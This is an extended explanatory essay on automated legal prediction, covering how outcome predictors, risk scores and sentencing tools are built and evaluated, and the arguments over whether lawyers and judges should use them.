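# Whether courts and lawyers should use automated legal prediction, and what oversight it needs

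## What automated legal prediction is and who uses it

Automated legal prediction is the use of statistical models or language models to estimate how a court will decide a case, or to give a judge a score that bears on bail or sentence. Lawyers have always made such estimates from experience, while the software bases them on records of past cases and usually expresses them as a number. A law firm may use that number to decide whether to take on a client, an insurer to decide how much money to set aside for a claim, and a judge to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

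People disagree about whether courts and lawyers should use automated legal prediction, and most take one of three positions. Some support its use wherever it is accurate, by judges as well as lawyers. Others would let litigants and their lawyers use it but keep the predictions from judges. A third group would tightly limit its use by everyone, including lawyers and litigants.

### Outcome predictions, risk scores and suggested sentences

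People often group three different products under names such as "predictive justice", but an argument that works against one may fail against another.

An outcome prediction is a model's estimate of how a court will decide a case, such as whether a judge will grant a motion to dismiss or a tribunal will find for the worker. Computer scientists usually call the task legal judgment prediction. Some use the phrase broadly. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, applied it to any choice a judge makes during a case, not only the final result.

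A risk score estimates what a defendant will do, such as miss a hearing or reoffend, rather than what the court will do. An officer usually fills in a form about the defendant's age, past convictions and past failures to appear, and the tool converts the answers into points or a band such as low, medium or high. COMPAS, the American score at the centre of a long dispute over racial fairness, is one example. A high score does not determine what the judge should do, because the law must still define how much risk justifies detention.

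Software can suggest a sentence by looking up earlier offenders with similar offences and records and reporting the range or the single figure that judges imposed on them. This overlaps with outcome prediction, because the same estimate of a prison term can be a forecast for a defence lawyer or a suggestion to a judge. One definition that Eliot quotes includes charges, fines and the "term of penalty" among the things a legal prediction model may predict.

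The products also differ in how easily they can be checked. An outcome prediction can be compared with the court's ruling. A risk score is harder to check, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A suggested sentence may exactly match past practice that was itself too harsh.

### From punched cards to language models

In 1897, before computers existed, Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, described the law as prophecies of what courts will do. Political scientists did most of the early quantitative work, and nearly all of it concerned the Supreme Court. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) traces computational studies of judges' votes back to the 1940s and 1950s. Eliot recounts that in 1957 Fred Kort gave numerical values to the facts of a set of decided cases and used a formula to predict the remaining cases in the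 same area of law. He deliberately ignored the reasons the Court had given.

Within a few years, researchers began using computers. Reed Lawlor applied them to cases on the right to counsel in the early 1960s. In 1963, Stuart Nagel compared three standard statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases from 1956 to 1960, using one punched card per case.

In all this work a person had to read each case and code its features by hand. In *Models for Predicting Legal Outcomes*, Ashley (2017) lists features that researchers came to use, including the names of judges and law firms, information about judges' attitudes, and trends in past decisions. For the Supreme Court's 2002 term, Theodore Ruger and colleagues tested a model with only six features against 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, and the model predicted more cases correctly. In 2017 Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues extended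 the approach to nearly two centuries of the Court's decisions.

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to work without hand-coded features. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from the text of its cases. *A Brief History of the Changing Roles of Case Prediction* treats this shift from features to text as one of the main changes in the field. Language models have since taken it further, because they can read a whole brief and answer questions about it.

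### Building an outcome predictor

Two projects from 2026 show the steps. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues built a predictor for ordinary American civil suits. Stiglitz built one for the Supreme Court.

Automated legal prediction starts with a collection of past cases. Lera and colleagues used 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 states, with 835,190 filings and orders in total. Stiglitz collected about a thousand Supreme Court decisions from the 2010 term onwards, each with the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. Any such collection is skewed by a selection effect, because only some disputes are filed, tried and published.

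Each case then needs a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. The choice of labels determines what the prediction means. Lera and colleagues used three labels (plaintiff win, plaintiff loss, settlement) and counted a dismissal on procedural grounds as a loss. The annotation guide in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, has the labels "win" and "lose" and puts claims that the worker withdrew or settled under "lose", so even a worker who accepted a generous settlement counts as having lost. A client who is told that such a model gives her a 30% chance of winning could easily misunderstand the figure, because she may not know that it treats settlements as losses.

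Next, the builder must convert the documents into data a model can process. Lera and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about every filing, such as the area of law, the relief sought and the status of pending motions. They also converted each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that filings with similar facts or arguments had similar lists. They used these lists to find the most similar earlier cases and count how often the plaintiff had won. After they added the track records of the judge and the law firms, every document had 98 features. The win rates in similar earlier cases were the strongest predictors, and using them resembles how a litigator reasons by analogy.

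The next step is training, in which the program predicts the outcome of a past case, compares the prediction with the label, adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Lera and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which are long series of small sets of branching rules, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Stiglitz further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on the justices' votes.

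A model can memorise the cases it has seen, so builders hold some back to test it. Both projects split their cases by date. Lera and colleagues trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the latest 20%, while Stiglitz trained on the terms up to 2023 and tested on 2024. If Stiglitz had split the cases at random, the model could have learned the tendencies of the 2024 term from other 2024 cases in the training set.

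Forecasting, in the strict sense, means predicting a decision using only information that existed before it was made. Lera and colleagues therefore excluded the filing that recorded each result and everything filed on or after that filing's date. If traces of the outcome remain in the text, a model can get the answer from them, a fault that researchers call leakage. Leakage is common enough that Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, judged that only about 7% of the papers they surveyed predicted court decisions at all.

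The finished model returns probabilities. In the civil-litigation project, it gives one for each of three outcomes and recalculates them at every filing, so a case with ten documents gets ten forecasts. Stiglitz's model gives the probability that each of the nine justices will vote to reverse, and a simulation then combines these into a single probability for the case.

Anyone with access to a general language model can ask it to predict a case's outcome. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), of the legal AI company JudicialMind, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the fact paragraphs of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Saka asked both models for the probability that the Court had found at least one violation and a score for each paragraph. The instructions were to reason from the facts alone, use the whole range from 0 to 1 and avoid bunching scores around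 0.5. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general models on every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term.

Lawyers can also ask legal AI assistants to predict how a court will rule. Contributors to the National Law Review gave three of these assistants, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, the same materials on *Chatrie v. United States*, a pending case about police use of phone-location data. All three predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2.

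A general model's knowledge of a court comes from its original training, which may well have included the judgments it is supposed to predict. The user also has no test on held-out cases to show how accurate the model is.

### Base rate and calibration

Readers need two ideas to interpret any figure these systems produce. Suppose a tribunal decides 100 claims and workers win 30 of them. The base rate for a win, meaning how often wins occur in the whole group, is 30%. A program that always predicts that the worker loses would be right in 70 cases, so 70% accuracy would be no achievement in this tribunal. Now suppose a model sorts the same claims as follows.

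| Chance of winning, according to the model | Number of claims | Claims that workers won |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 |

This model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the results in each group of claims. If a user treats every claim with a probability above 50% as a predicted win, the model is right in 82 of the 100 cases, 12 more than the program that predicts without reading the claims.

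Calibration alone is not enough. A program that gave all 100 workers a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would give no worker any information about her own claim. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. If workers had won only 11 of the 20 claims in the bottom row, the model would still have been right about most of those claims, but a worker who turned down a settlement because of the 80% estimate would have relied on a figure 25 points too high. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between each group's stated probability and its actual win rate, weighted by group size. If the other groups had no gap, a 25-point gap on a fifth of the claims would produce an error of 5 points.

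Base rates in real courts can be very lopsided. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases in Saka's full test set, and always guessing "reverse" would have been right for 73% of the Supreme Court cases in Stiglitz's test term. Base rates also change over time. In Lera and colleagues' full sample, plaintiffs lost 44% of cases, won 22% and settled 34%, but in the later cases used for testing, settlement was the most common outcome, at 45% of filings.

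Stiglitz reports a calibration error of about 6 points for the justices' votes. Saka found about 16 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 for GPT-5.5, on a sample with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Saka then combined the models' paragraph scores using formulas that started from the 89.8% base rate. The error rose to about 46 points for both models, because the formulas pushed many cases towards "violation" in a sample where half had none. A tool that applies one court's base rate to a different mix of cases can make the same error, however well it reads the facts.

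### Who uses predictions, and what for

Litigants use forecasts to decide whether to sue, whether to settle and for how much. Prediction tools are most useful to parties still choosing between a lawsuit and arbitration or mediation, according to Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association (Axios, *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule*).

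Lawyers often face the choice earlier, when a potential client calls. A firm that earns a share of the winnings wants to know which cases will pay. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) describes plaintiff firms using AI to find the cases most likely to bring a large jury award. Lawyers also use forecasts to choose a court, decide whether a motion is worth its cost and study the other side.

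Insurers use forecasts to set reserves and price settlement offers, and they have far more data than plaintiff firms. CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026), the transcript of a meeting at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, quotes Pat Wilburn, chief executive of the start-up Predict.Law, on the difference. He said a plaintiff firm has about 50 cases a month, while an insurer has 100,000 or even a million in its records. Litigation funders, who pay for a lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds, need a probability of success to price their stake. Axios cites a count of at least 44 such funders in the United States, which committed more than $3.2 billion in 2022.

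Judges mostly encounter prediction as a risk score at a bail or sentencing hearing. Some writers want to give them outcome predictions too. *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* reports proposals that judges use a predictor while drafting to find patterns in similar cases, or even that a "monitor" show them what the rational decision would be in light of past cases. Probation officers often enter the answers that produce a risk score, and they use the score in reports to the court and in deciding how closely to supervise someone.

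### The commercial tools

The best-known forecasting product in the United States is probably Pre/Dicta, which launched in 2022. Pre/Dicta (2023) claims 85% accuracy on motions to dismiss in all 94 federal district courts and says it needs only a case number or caption. "We don't look at the law or the facts," its chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, told Axios. The system instead uses about 120 data points, including the judge's law school, net worth, earlier career and record when large firms appear. It is therefore a form of judge analytics, meaning statistics or predictions about how a named judge rules.

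The 85% figure should be compared with a base rate. Axios gives dismissal rates of 58% and 59% for Republican and Democratic appointees in suits against corporations, so guessing "dismissed" every time would be right in nearly six out of ten such cases. The figure also covers less of the product than a buyer might assume. When Pre/Dicta added summary judgment, class certification and two other kinds of motion, LawSites' *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023) pointed out that for these motions it modelled likelihoods from profiles of judges and cases and did not predict the ruling. LawSites' *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the company had expanded into appeals and said it had trained on 15 million past federal cases.

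In *Predictive Justice*, Hendrix collects what several competitors say about themselves. Lex Machina, a LexisNexis product, advertises 45 million documents from more than ten million cases, and offers counts of what judges, firms and parties have done, including damages and timing. Ex Parte says its engine, which it developed on patent appeals, predicts the probability of winning or losing. Theo AI offers to estimate the odds of success and the likely range of recovery from a description of the facts.

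Predict.Law estimates what an injury case is worth. In the CodeX demonstration, Wilburn uploaded the papers of a fictitious car-crash victim in Miami, and within about ten seconds the system returned a most likely award of $133,000, based on a database of more than 20,000 earlier cases. He said that the product does not predict liability. The $133,000 therefore assumes that the client wins. If her chance of winning were one in two, the claim would be worth about half that before costs. A lawyer would have to get that probability from another source.

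For a survey from early 2026, Pacesetter Research, part of Law.com Compass, asked AI and innovation leaders at 300 US law firms whether AI could accurately predict the results of legal cases. Of these, 62% said yes, with some limitations, 17% said the tools were not accurate enough, and 21% were unsure. *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts*, Bardash's article on the survey for Law.com's Legaltech News, adds that attorneys more often use the tools to confirm their thinking about strategy, or to find holes in it, than to calculate the odds of winning. The respondents' job is to follow AI for their firms, so the 62% is a poor guide to what litigators in general think. The survey also recorded only opinions about accuracy and did not test forecasts against judgments.

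## The case for using prediction wherever it is accurate

Supporters of this view note that clients already pay lawyers for predictions. In a 2013 article on quantitative legal prediction, Daniel Martin Katz pointed out that lawyers constantly answer questions such as whether a client has a case and how much she stands to lose. If a model can answer these questions more accurately than lawyers can, supporters argue, clients are worse off without its estimates, and so are litigants whose judges refuse to look at them.

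### Law that people can know in advance

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto, has made the most ambitious version of the argument. In 2016 he used the phrase "legal singularity" for a future in which abundant data and better methods of inference have made legal uncertainty obsolete. He and Abdi Aidid developed the idea in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. People would still argue about the facts, but once they agreed on them, the legal consequences would be clear. A company could find out before hiring a driver whether a court would treat him as an employee. Part of the appeal is moral, because people can follow rules only if they can find out what they are.

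Alarie also has a commercial interest in the idea, as a co-founder of the Toronto company Blue J. Gans (2024) reports in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* that Blue J trained its algorithms on tax law and precedents and assesses likely outcomes for accountants, lawyers and even judges. These tax questions suit prediction because courts repeatedly answer them by weighing the same factors.

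*Problems with Probability*, by Casey and Niblett (another co-founder of Blue J), gives the example of a cyclist, Pattie, who is hurt when she swerves to avoid a car speeding the wrong way down a street. The driver, Xavier, delivers for a company, which must pay only if he is its employee. Canadian courts decide this using factors such as how much control the company had over him, whether he drove his own car and whether he stood to make a profit or a loss. A model compares his situation with decided cases and returns an 80% probability that a court would find him to be an employee.

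The legal singularity can happen only if most legal uncertainty comes from a lack of information that more data can supply. The civil-litigation study by Lera and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Richer information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in cases that were already predictable but added little in unpredictable ones. Forecasts also did not become more certain as the court file grew, once the researchers accounted for the length of the case. Tort cases were the most predictable, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were among the least. Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from private facts that never reach the file and some from unsettled law, and data from more past cases would not resolve either kind.

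Supporters can reply that well-calibrated models are enough, even if some of the law is unpredictable, because users can tell which forecasts to act on. Lera and colleagues found that only 61% of all forecasts were correct, but that 95–97% were correct when the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%. This is a good answer, though more modest than the legal singularity, because it supports relying on prediction only when the model is very confident and leaves the hard cases as uncertain as before.

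### How a shared forecast can settle a case

Most lawsuits end without a trial, so much of the argument for prediction is about settlement. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Big Data* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2015) observes that lawyers have always negotiated with a forecast of the trial in mind.

Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100, and a trial would cost each side 20. She puts her chance of winning at 70%, so she expects to net 50 from a trial and will not settle for less. The defendant puts her chance at 20%, so he expects to lose 20 in damages and 20 in costs, and will not offer more than 40. No settlement satisfies both, so they go to trial and spend a combined 40 on costs.

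If both believed that her chance was 50%, she would accept 30 or more and he would pay up to 70, so any sum in that range would settle the case. In general, a deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the stake, is no larger than the two sides' combined costs. In the first version, the gap was worth 50 and the combined costs were only 40, so no deal was possible.

A forecast can produce a settlement if both sides believe it, even if it is wrong, but its accuracy determines whether the settlement amount is fair. If the plaintiff's real chance of winning was 80% and a faulty model led both sides to believe it was 50%, they would probably settle for about 50% of the amount at stake, when an accurate forecast would have brought her about 80%.

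The best evidence that forecasts change behaviour comes from Mexico City's labour court. The court receives more than 35,000 cases a year and finishes fewer than 30,000. Nearly all concern dismissed workers who say they never got their severance pay. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) found that workers and employers there were both overconfident. Their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to far more than 100%, as in the example above, where the plaintiff gives herself 70% and the defendant gives himself 80%.

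The researchers trained models on 5,000 finished cases and gave the parties in randomly chosen lawsuits a prediction for their own case. In the first phase, which began in 2016 and covered lawsuits at any stage, same-day settlements rose by 75%. A second phase, at the first hearing, had a similar effect. The difference remained 42 months later, which suggests that the predictions led to additional settlements rather than just earlier ones.

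The predictions had an effect only when the worker was present. When only the lawyer attended, they made no difference even in the long run, and Sadka and colleagues infer that lawyers did not pass the information on. The effect also appeared only among workers with private lawyers, who usually take an initial fee and 30% of what the worker recovers. A lawyer with many cases can wait years for a large but uncertain award, while a client who has just lost her job may badly need a smaller sum now.

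This was a randomised trial with real money at stake, so it is much stronger evidence than a model of bargaining. But it took place in a court where the parties knew unusually little. Only about 55% of the court's cases settled, compared with 80–90% in richer countries, and most of the workers had never been to court before. When both sides are insurers whose lawyers handle the same kind of claim every week, they have less to learn from a forecast.

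There is also a theoretical reason why forecasts might reduce settlement. People who dislike risk settle partly to escape it, so a forecast that removes the uncertainty also removes a motive to compromise. Dickinson and Hunnicutt (2005), in *Does fact-finding promote settlement?*, tested this by giving non-binding recommendations to people bargaining with each other. The recommendations significantly increased settlement, so any "chilling" effect in that setting was too weak to reduce settlement overall. However, Lera and colleagues found settlement most common in cases of intermediate predictability, not in the most predictable ones, probably because a defendant who is almost sure to win has little reason to pay. Nobody showed those forecasts to the parties, so we cannot infer from this pattern how they would have reacted.

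However, Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that generative AI reduces the incentive to settle by making litigation cheaper. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for 100 and puts her chance of winning at 65%, while the defendant puts it at 40%. If each side's costs are 20, she will accept 45 or more and he will pay up to 60, so they can settle. If AI halves their costs, she needs at least 55 and he will pay only 50, so they go to trial. Supporters of prediction can answer that AI also narrows the gap between the two estimates, but this example doesn't establish which effect is larger. Thompson expects more litigation in tort law, where people rarely have a contract that could have prevented the dispute. He doesn't consider this entirely bad, because he thinks more lawsuits would lead courts to overturn inefficient rules faster. Conversely, more settlements could slow that process, because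 a settlement saves the parties money but leaves no judgment to guide later courts.

Niblett and his colleague Albert Yoon, whom Gans cites on how AI can resolve disagreements, argue that prediction helps most when the parties accept the same facts and one of them has misunderstood how a well-defined rule applies. It helps less when they dispute the facts, because the relevant information is usually private and a model trained on public judgments has no access to it. An 80% forecast that Xavier is an employee will not lead Pattie and the company to agree if the company denies that he was driving. The parties may also disagree about which rule governs the case.

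Casey and Niblett reply that AI can help to establish facts too. In their example, a camera has caught a blurred image of the car's licence plate, and recognition software finds it 80% likely that the car was Xavier's. This works where a camera or a medical scan has recorded something. But many civil disputes depend on what two people said to each other in an unrecorded conversation, and AI cannot help to establish that.

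### Who would buy a forecast, and who would show it

The settlement calculation assumes that both sides see the same forecast. Gans asked whether either side would pay for one, and whether the buyer would share it. In his model, the forecast is always right, and the buyer can either show it to the other side in a form they can trust or keep it private.

Suppose both sides in the earlier case, with a stake of 100 and costs of 20 each, agree from the start that the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning. They would settle at 50 without a forecast. If the plaintiff bought one and it favoured her, she would show it and collect 100. If it went against her, she would keep quiet, but a defendant who knew she had bought it would guess why and pay nothing. She would therefore average 50, the same as she would get by settling without it. Gans concludes that parties with the same expectations settle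 without buying a forecast and save the fee.

A forecast can change the settlement amount even if nobody buys it. If a trial would cost the plaintiff 30 and the defendant only 10, her weaker bargaining position would normally lower the settlement to 40. In Gans's model, offering a forecast for 4 raises the settlement to 43, because the plaintiff could buy the forecast and do better than 40.

Parties who disagree have a reason to buy a forecast. If their estimates are 70% and 20%, each side would pay up to 20, the trial cost it expects to save. Only one side needs to buy the forecast, because the other can infer what it predicts from whether the buyer discloses it. Gans finds that if the two sides' trial costs differ enough, one of them buys the forecast and the case settles, even if it would otherwise have gone to trial.

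This works only if each side knows whether the other has bought a forecast. Gans expects companies to sell subscriptions rather than single predictions, which would make it hard for an opponent to tell whether a law firm has run a particular case. General language models make the problem worse, because a party can privately ask several of them at almost no cost and show the other side only the most favourable answer. Gans acknowledges that with an imperfect forecast the parties' beliefs would not become common knowledge and demand for forecasts would be lower. The Mexican trial avoided the difficulty because researchers working with the court supplied the predictions, so neither party chose the model or decided whether to reveal its answer. The settlement argument is therefore stronger for forecasts from a neutral source than for those each side buys for itself.

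Companies can also use prediction in negotiations. *Predicting negotiation behavior to support decision making in civil dispute resolution* describes a model that estimates an opponent's next offer in low-value British injury claims. The paper reports that using the model could give both sides better outcomes, but its evidence comes from only 88 claims.

### Advice for people without lawyers

A lawyer's opinion on a claim for a few thousand dollars can cost more than the claim is worth, so many people decide whether to sue without one. Once a model has been built, each forecast costs very little. Wider access is one theme of Alarie's interview with Tews (2026) in *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*. *Conflict Analytics* describes a Canadian pilot for small claims in which people without lawyers answer questions about their situation. The system analyses past cases and negotiated agreements to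 predict how a court is likely to resolve the dispute.

The third phase of the Mexican experiment tested this idea directly. Sadka and colleagues gave predictions to recently dismissed workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet hired anyone to represent them. These workers were more likely than untreated workers to settle before filing a lawsuit. Two months later, they were also 7% less likely to say that they lacked enough food or could not pay for basic services.

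These workers had good reason to want advice from someone other than a lawyer. In surveys, 38% of plaintiffs had found their lawyer on the pavement outside the court. Private lawyers filed much larger claims than free public lawyers but recovered no more, and their clients ended up with less after fees.

A critic could object that accurate forecasts lead people to accept injustice. Mexican law entitled most dismissed workers to at least 90 days' wages, but plaintiffs received about half of that on average. More than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing, because firms hid their assets, went bankrupt or paid bribes. Plaintiffs recovered only 20% of what they claimed, according to VoxDev, which publishes summaries of development research. A worker who gets advice from a good model trained on these results will be told to settle for less than she is owed, and employers who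 evade judgments will benefit.

The researchers reply that the typical plaintiff still gained, because she received money early that she would otherwise have waited years for and might never have collected. This is convincing for the individual worker, but her gain doesn't help the next worker if employers learn that evading payment keeps settlements low. The objection also shows that an adviser must be clear about what the model predicts, since a forecast of winning would have badly misled people in a court where winners so often collected nothing.

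### Like cases treated alike

People who want judges to use prediction usually appeal to consistency. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. Two defendants with the same record who commit the same crime may get very different sentences because they came before different judges, or before the same judge on different days. An algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, so it has no noise of this kind. A study of New York bail cases by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues is the best-known evidence that an algorithm could also decide better than judges.

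The economist Daniel Chen has worked on measuring the variation. His slides *AI and Rule of Law* describe equal treatment as decisions that depend only on relevant features of a case and are unrelated to things such as race, a person's name, the weather, football or the time of the judge's lunch. A predictive model can test this. If weather data makes forecasts of a judge's rulings more accurate, something other than the law is probably affecting them. In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses*, Chen adds that differences in how accurately a model predicts judges' rulings can reveal indifference. A judge whose rulings can be predicted from a few crude facts may be paying little attention to the people in front of her.

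This use of prediction does not require judges to see a forecast before ruling, so a person could accept Chen's method and still oppose showing predictions to judges. In *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law*, Chen hopes to use such findings to remove bias from the law.

One objection is that a model trained on biased decisions will consistently repeat the bias. Chen agrees, and warns in his slides that accuracy "is not always a good thing" because past decisions can reflect bias. Supporters reply that an algorithm is easier to correct than a judge, since anyone with access can run it on thousands of cases, change one feature and see whether the output changes. This helps only if someone has that access and runs the tests.

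Casey and Niblett also argue that predictions could help courts decide cases faster. Of the 270,266 civil disputes that Ontario's courts resolved in 2019–20, about 15% had taken more than two years, and the average civil case took 637 days in France and 674 in Italy. But Casey and Niblett reject the most natural use of these predictions, which is to hold a defendant liable whenever the predicted probability of liability is above 50%.

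Their reason is that this rule would change the law. Suppose both sides agree that a plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning $1 million. Today they would settle for about $800,000. If the court turned every forecast above 50% into a win, she would be certain to win and the settlement would rise to nearly $1 million. A plaintiff with a 20% chance, whose claim is now worth about $200,000, would get nothing. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (Niblett, 2025), a talk at the University of Hong Kong, took up the same problem. Niblett described empirical work on how settlements change when parties bargain with an algorithm in mind. He expected benefits such as less delay and fewer frivolous suits, but called the effect of judges' use of AI on legal outcomes "underexplored".

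The consistency argument conflicts with Casey and Niblett's warning. In 100 cases like Pattie's, human judges would find for the company in 20, and under a 50% rule the company would lose all 100. If those 20 results came only from the luck of which judge heard the case, Kahneman and his co-authors would want them removed. But Casey and Niblett point out that they may also reflect facts that the model leaves out, such as a written agreement that the driver could refuse jobs. In that case the 20 companies deserved to win, and the rule would treat different cases alike. A judge cannot tell from an 80% forecast which explanation is correct. The argument for giving judges predictions therefore needs evidence about why similar-looking cases come out differently, as well as evidence that the predictions are accurate.

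Some people argue that machines should have no role in judging because litigants want a human to hear them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) tested that intuition. According to the HKU Bulletin (2021), people saw human judges as fairer, but an AI judge that offered a hearing and an understandable decision seemed as fair to them as a human judge who offered neither. This comparison favors the AI judge, because most courts offer a hearing and many give reasons. Chen also cautioned that people's beliefs about fairness can be wrong.

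People may become less sceptical of AI in legal disputes after experiencing it, when the parties keep control. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2025) reports an online experiment with 1,000 people. Participants were considerably sceptical about AI in court mediation, but noticeably less so after going through the process and reading the AI's settlement proposal. Parties can refuse such a proposal, unlike a judgment.

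## The case for letting parties predict but keeping predictions from judges

Many people who welcome lawyers' use of forecasts do not want judges to use them. They argue that an 80% chance that Xavier is an employee is useful advice for Pattie but gives the judge who hears her claim no reason to rule for her. More accurate software would not change their minds, because they think a judge has to answer a different question.

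The US Supreme Court already roughly follows this division. *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the advocate Neal Katyal prepared for the Court's tariffs case with a Harvey AI model trained on 25 years of Supreme Court papers. He said it had predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". A few days later, Justice Amy Coney Barrett said that the Court itself was not using AI. Her reason was security, however, which would no longer apply if the Court had a secure system.

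The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) recounts that in March 2026, Justice Samuel Alito asked an advocate who had used Claude to automate an oral argument whether the Court should ask Claude to decide the case. Other justices laughed, and the advocate said no. It is harder to explain why the answer should still be no if such a system is usually right.

### The client's question and the judge's question

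Holmes gave the classic account of law from the client's side in his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law". He described a "bad man" who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to avoid punishment and damages. This man needs to know what the courts will do to him if he acts a certain way, so a statement of the law is useful to him as a prediction. An honest company deciding how to classify its drivers needs the same information.

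H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this account does not fit the judge. A judge who asks whether Xavier is an employee is not trying to predict her own ruling. If the law were only a prediction of that ruling, she could never get the law wrong, because any ruling would make the prediction true. Hart said that she takes an internal point of view, treating the rule as a standard she ought to follow and as the justification for her decision. An outsider can treat the rule merely as evidence of what she is likely to do. Hart compared her to the scorer in a game, whose ruling is final but who still has to apply the scoring rule.

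For example, Stiglitz's Supreme Court model learned that Justice Clarence Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sonia Sotomayor is critical of the respondent at oral argument. An advocate can use that pattern to estimate her chances, but it gives Thomas no reason to reverse, and he could not cite it in an opinion.

According to Fischer, Sotomayor has called it "a very bad thing" that a computer system reportedly predicts the Court so well, because it shows that "we're way too predictable". Whether she is right depends on what makes the Court predictable. Clear law makes rulings predictable and lets people plan their lives, but votes that follow from the justices' known sympathies can be just as easy to forecast. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court issues many of its most controversial rulings. He thinks it did so well because these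 cases tend to divide the justices along ideological and other familiar lines.

A court can help litigants predict without consulting predictions itself. According to Stiglitz, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, began telling parties earlier which judges would hear their case, partly in the hope that some parties would settle. It now tells them about two months before argument, while some other appeals courts wait until the morning of argument.

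### From a test score to a single case

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, asked what a judge can learn from a prediction about the case in front of her. They think it is a mistake to reason that, because a model has done well on past cases, its answer is probably what most competent judges would decide, and that a judge should therefore depart from it only if her case is unusual.

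Suppose a model was tested on past cases, and workers won 80% of those in which it predicted they would win. That rate will hold for next year's cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model got its earlier answers right for the right reasons.

Even if all that is true, the model's 80% success rate describes a group of cases, and the judge has to decide one. She can apply that rate to her case only if nothing else she knows about the case is relevant. But she has read the contract and heard the witnesses, so she always knows more than the model's answer and its success rate. Bex and Prakken compare this to an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only the proportions should expect to draw a red ball. But if the person who filled the urn tells them that the blue balls went in last and nobody shook it, they would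 be irrational to keep expecting a red ball from the top. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, because the same case belongs to many groups, or reference classes, with different success rates.

A judge also cannot tell from a model's average accuracy whether it predicts cases like hers well. Suppose a model is right in all of 60 clear cases and in half of 40 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but in a hard case it is no better than a coin toss. The judge has to study her case to find out whether it is hard, and Bex and Prakken argue that by then she can ignore the prediction.

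Better models have weakened this part of the argument. Bex and Prakken objected that a model may assign a high probability to a wrong answer, but the most confident forecasts in the study by Lera and colleagues were nearly always right. A model like theirs can therefore help separate clear cases from hard ones. It still can't take account of testimony it never received, and its success rate describes a group of cases, though a narrower one.

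The reference-class argument also applies to a lawyer, who knows things about her client's case that the model leaves out. It shows that she should adjust the forecast rather than discard it, so it can't by itself explain why parties should see predictions and judges should not. Hart's distinction explains the difference. Even a forecast based on every fact in the case would only predict what the court will do. That answers the lawyer's question, but the judge still has to decide how the court should rule.

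### When a correct prediction is a wrong decision

A judge decides a case, while an outcome predictor estimates what a judge will decide. Bex and Prakken use this difference to answer supporters of prediction, who often point out that a doctor may have good reason to consult software that detects skin cancer better than she does. They reply that the doctor and the software do the same job, since both look for cancer, and that a laboratory can check their answers by examining the cells. If past judges misread a statute, however, an outcome predictor that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. Galli and Sartor, who are more open to these tools, likewise say in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* that such systems anticipate the decisions judges might take and do not supply the correct one.

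This objection doesn't apply to risk scores, because a judge deciding on bail has to estimate the same risk herself. Someone could therefore accept risk scores and still refuse to show judges outcome predictions. Risk scores still have the reference-class problem, because the judge may know something about the defendant that the score leaves out.

Using the same model in every court also does not guarantee that judges treat like cases alike, because the model may miss similarities and differences that matter in law. One driver's contract might say that he "may refuse jobs" and another's that he "may not refuse jobs". A model that relies on word patterns could treat them as nearly identical, although the difference might decide whether the driver is an employee. It could also treat two cases as different because of wording that has no legal importance.

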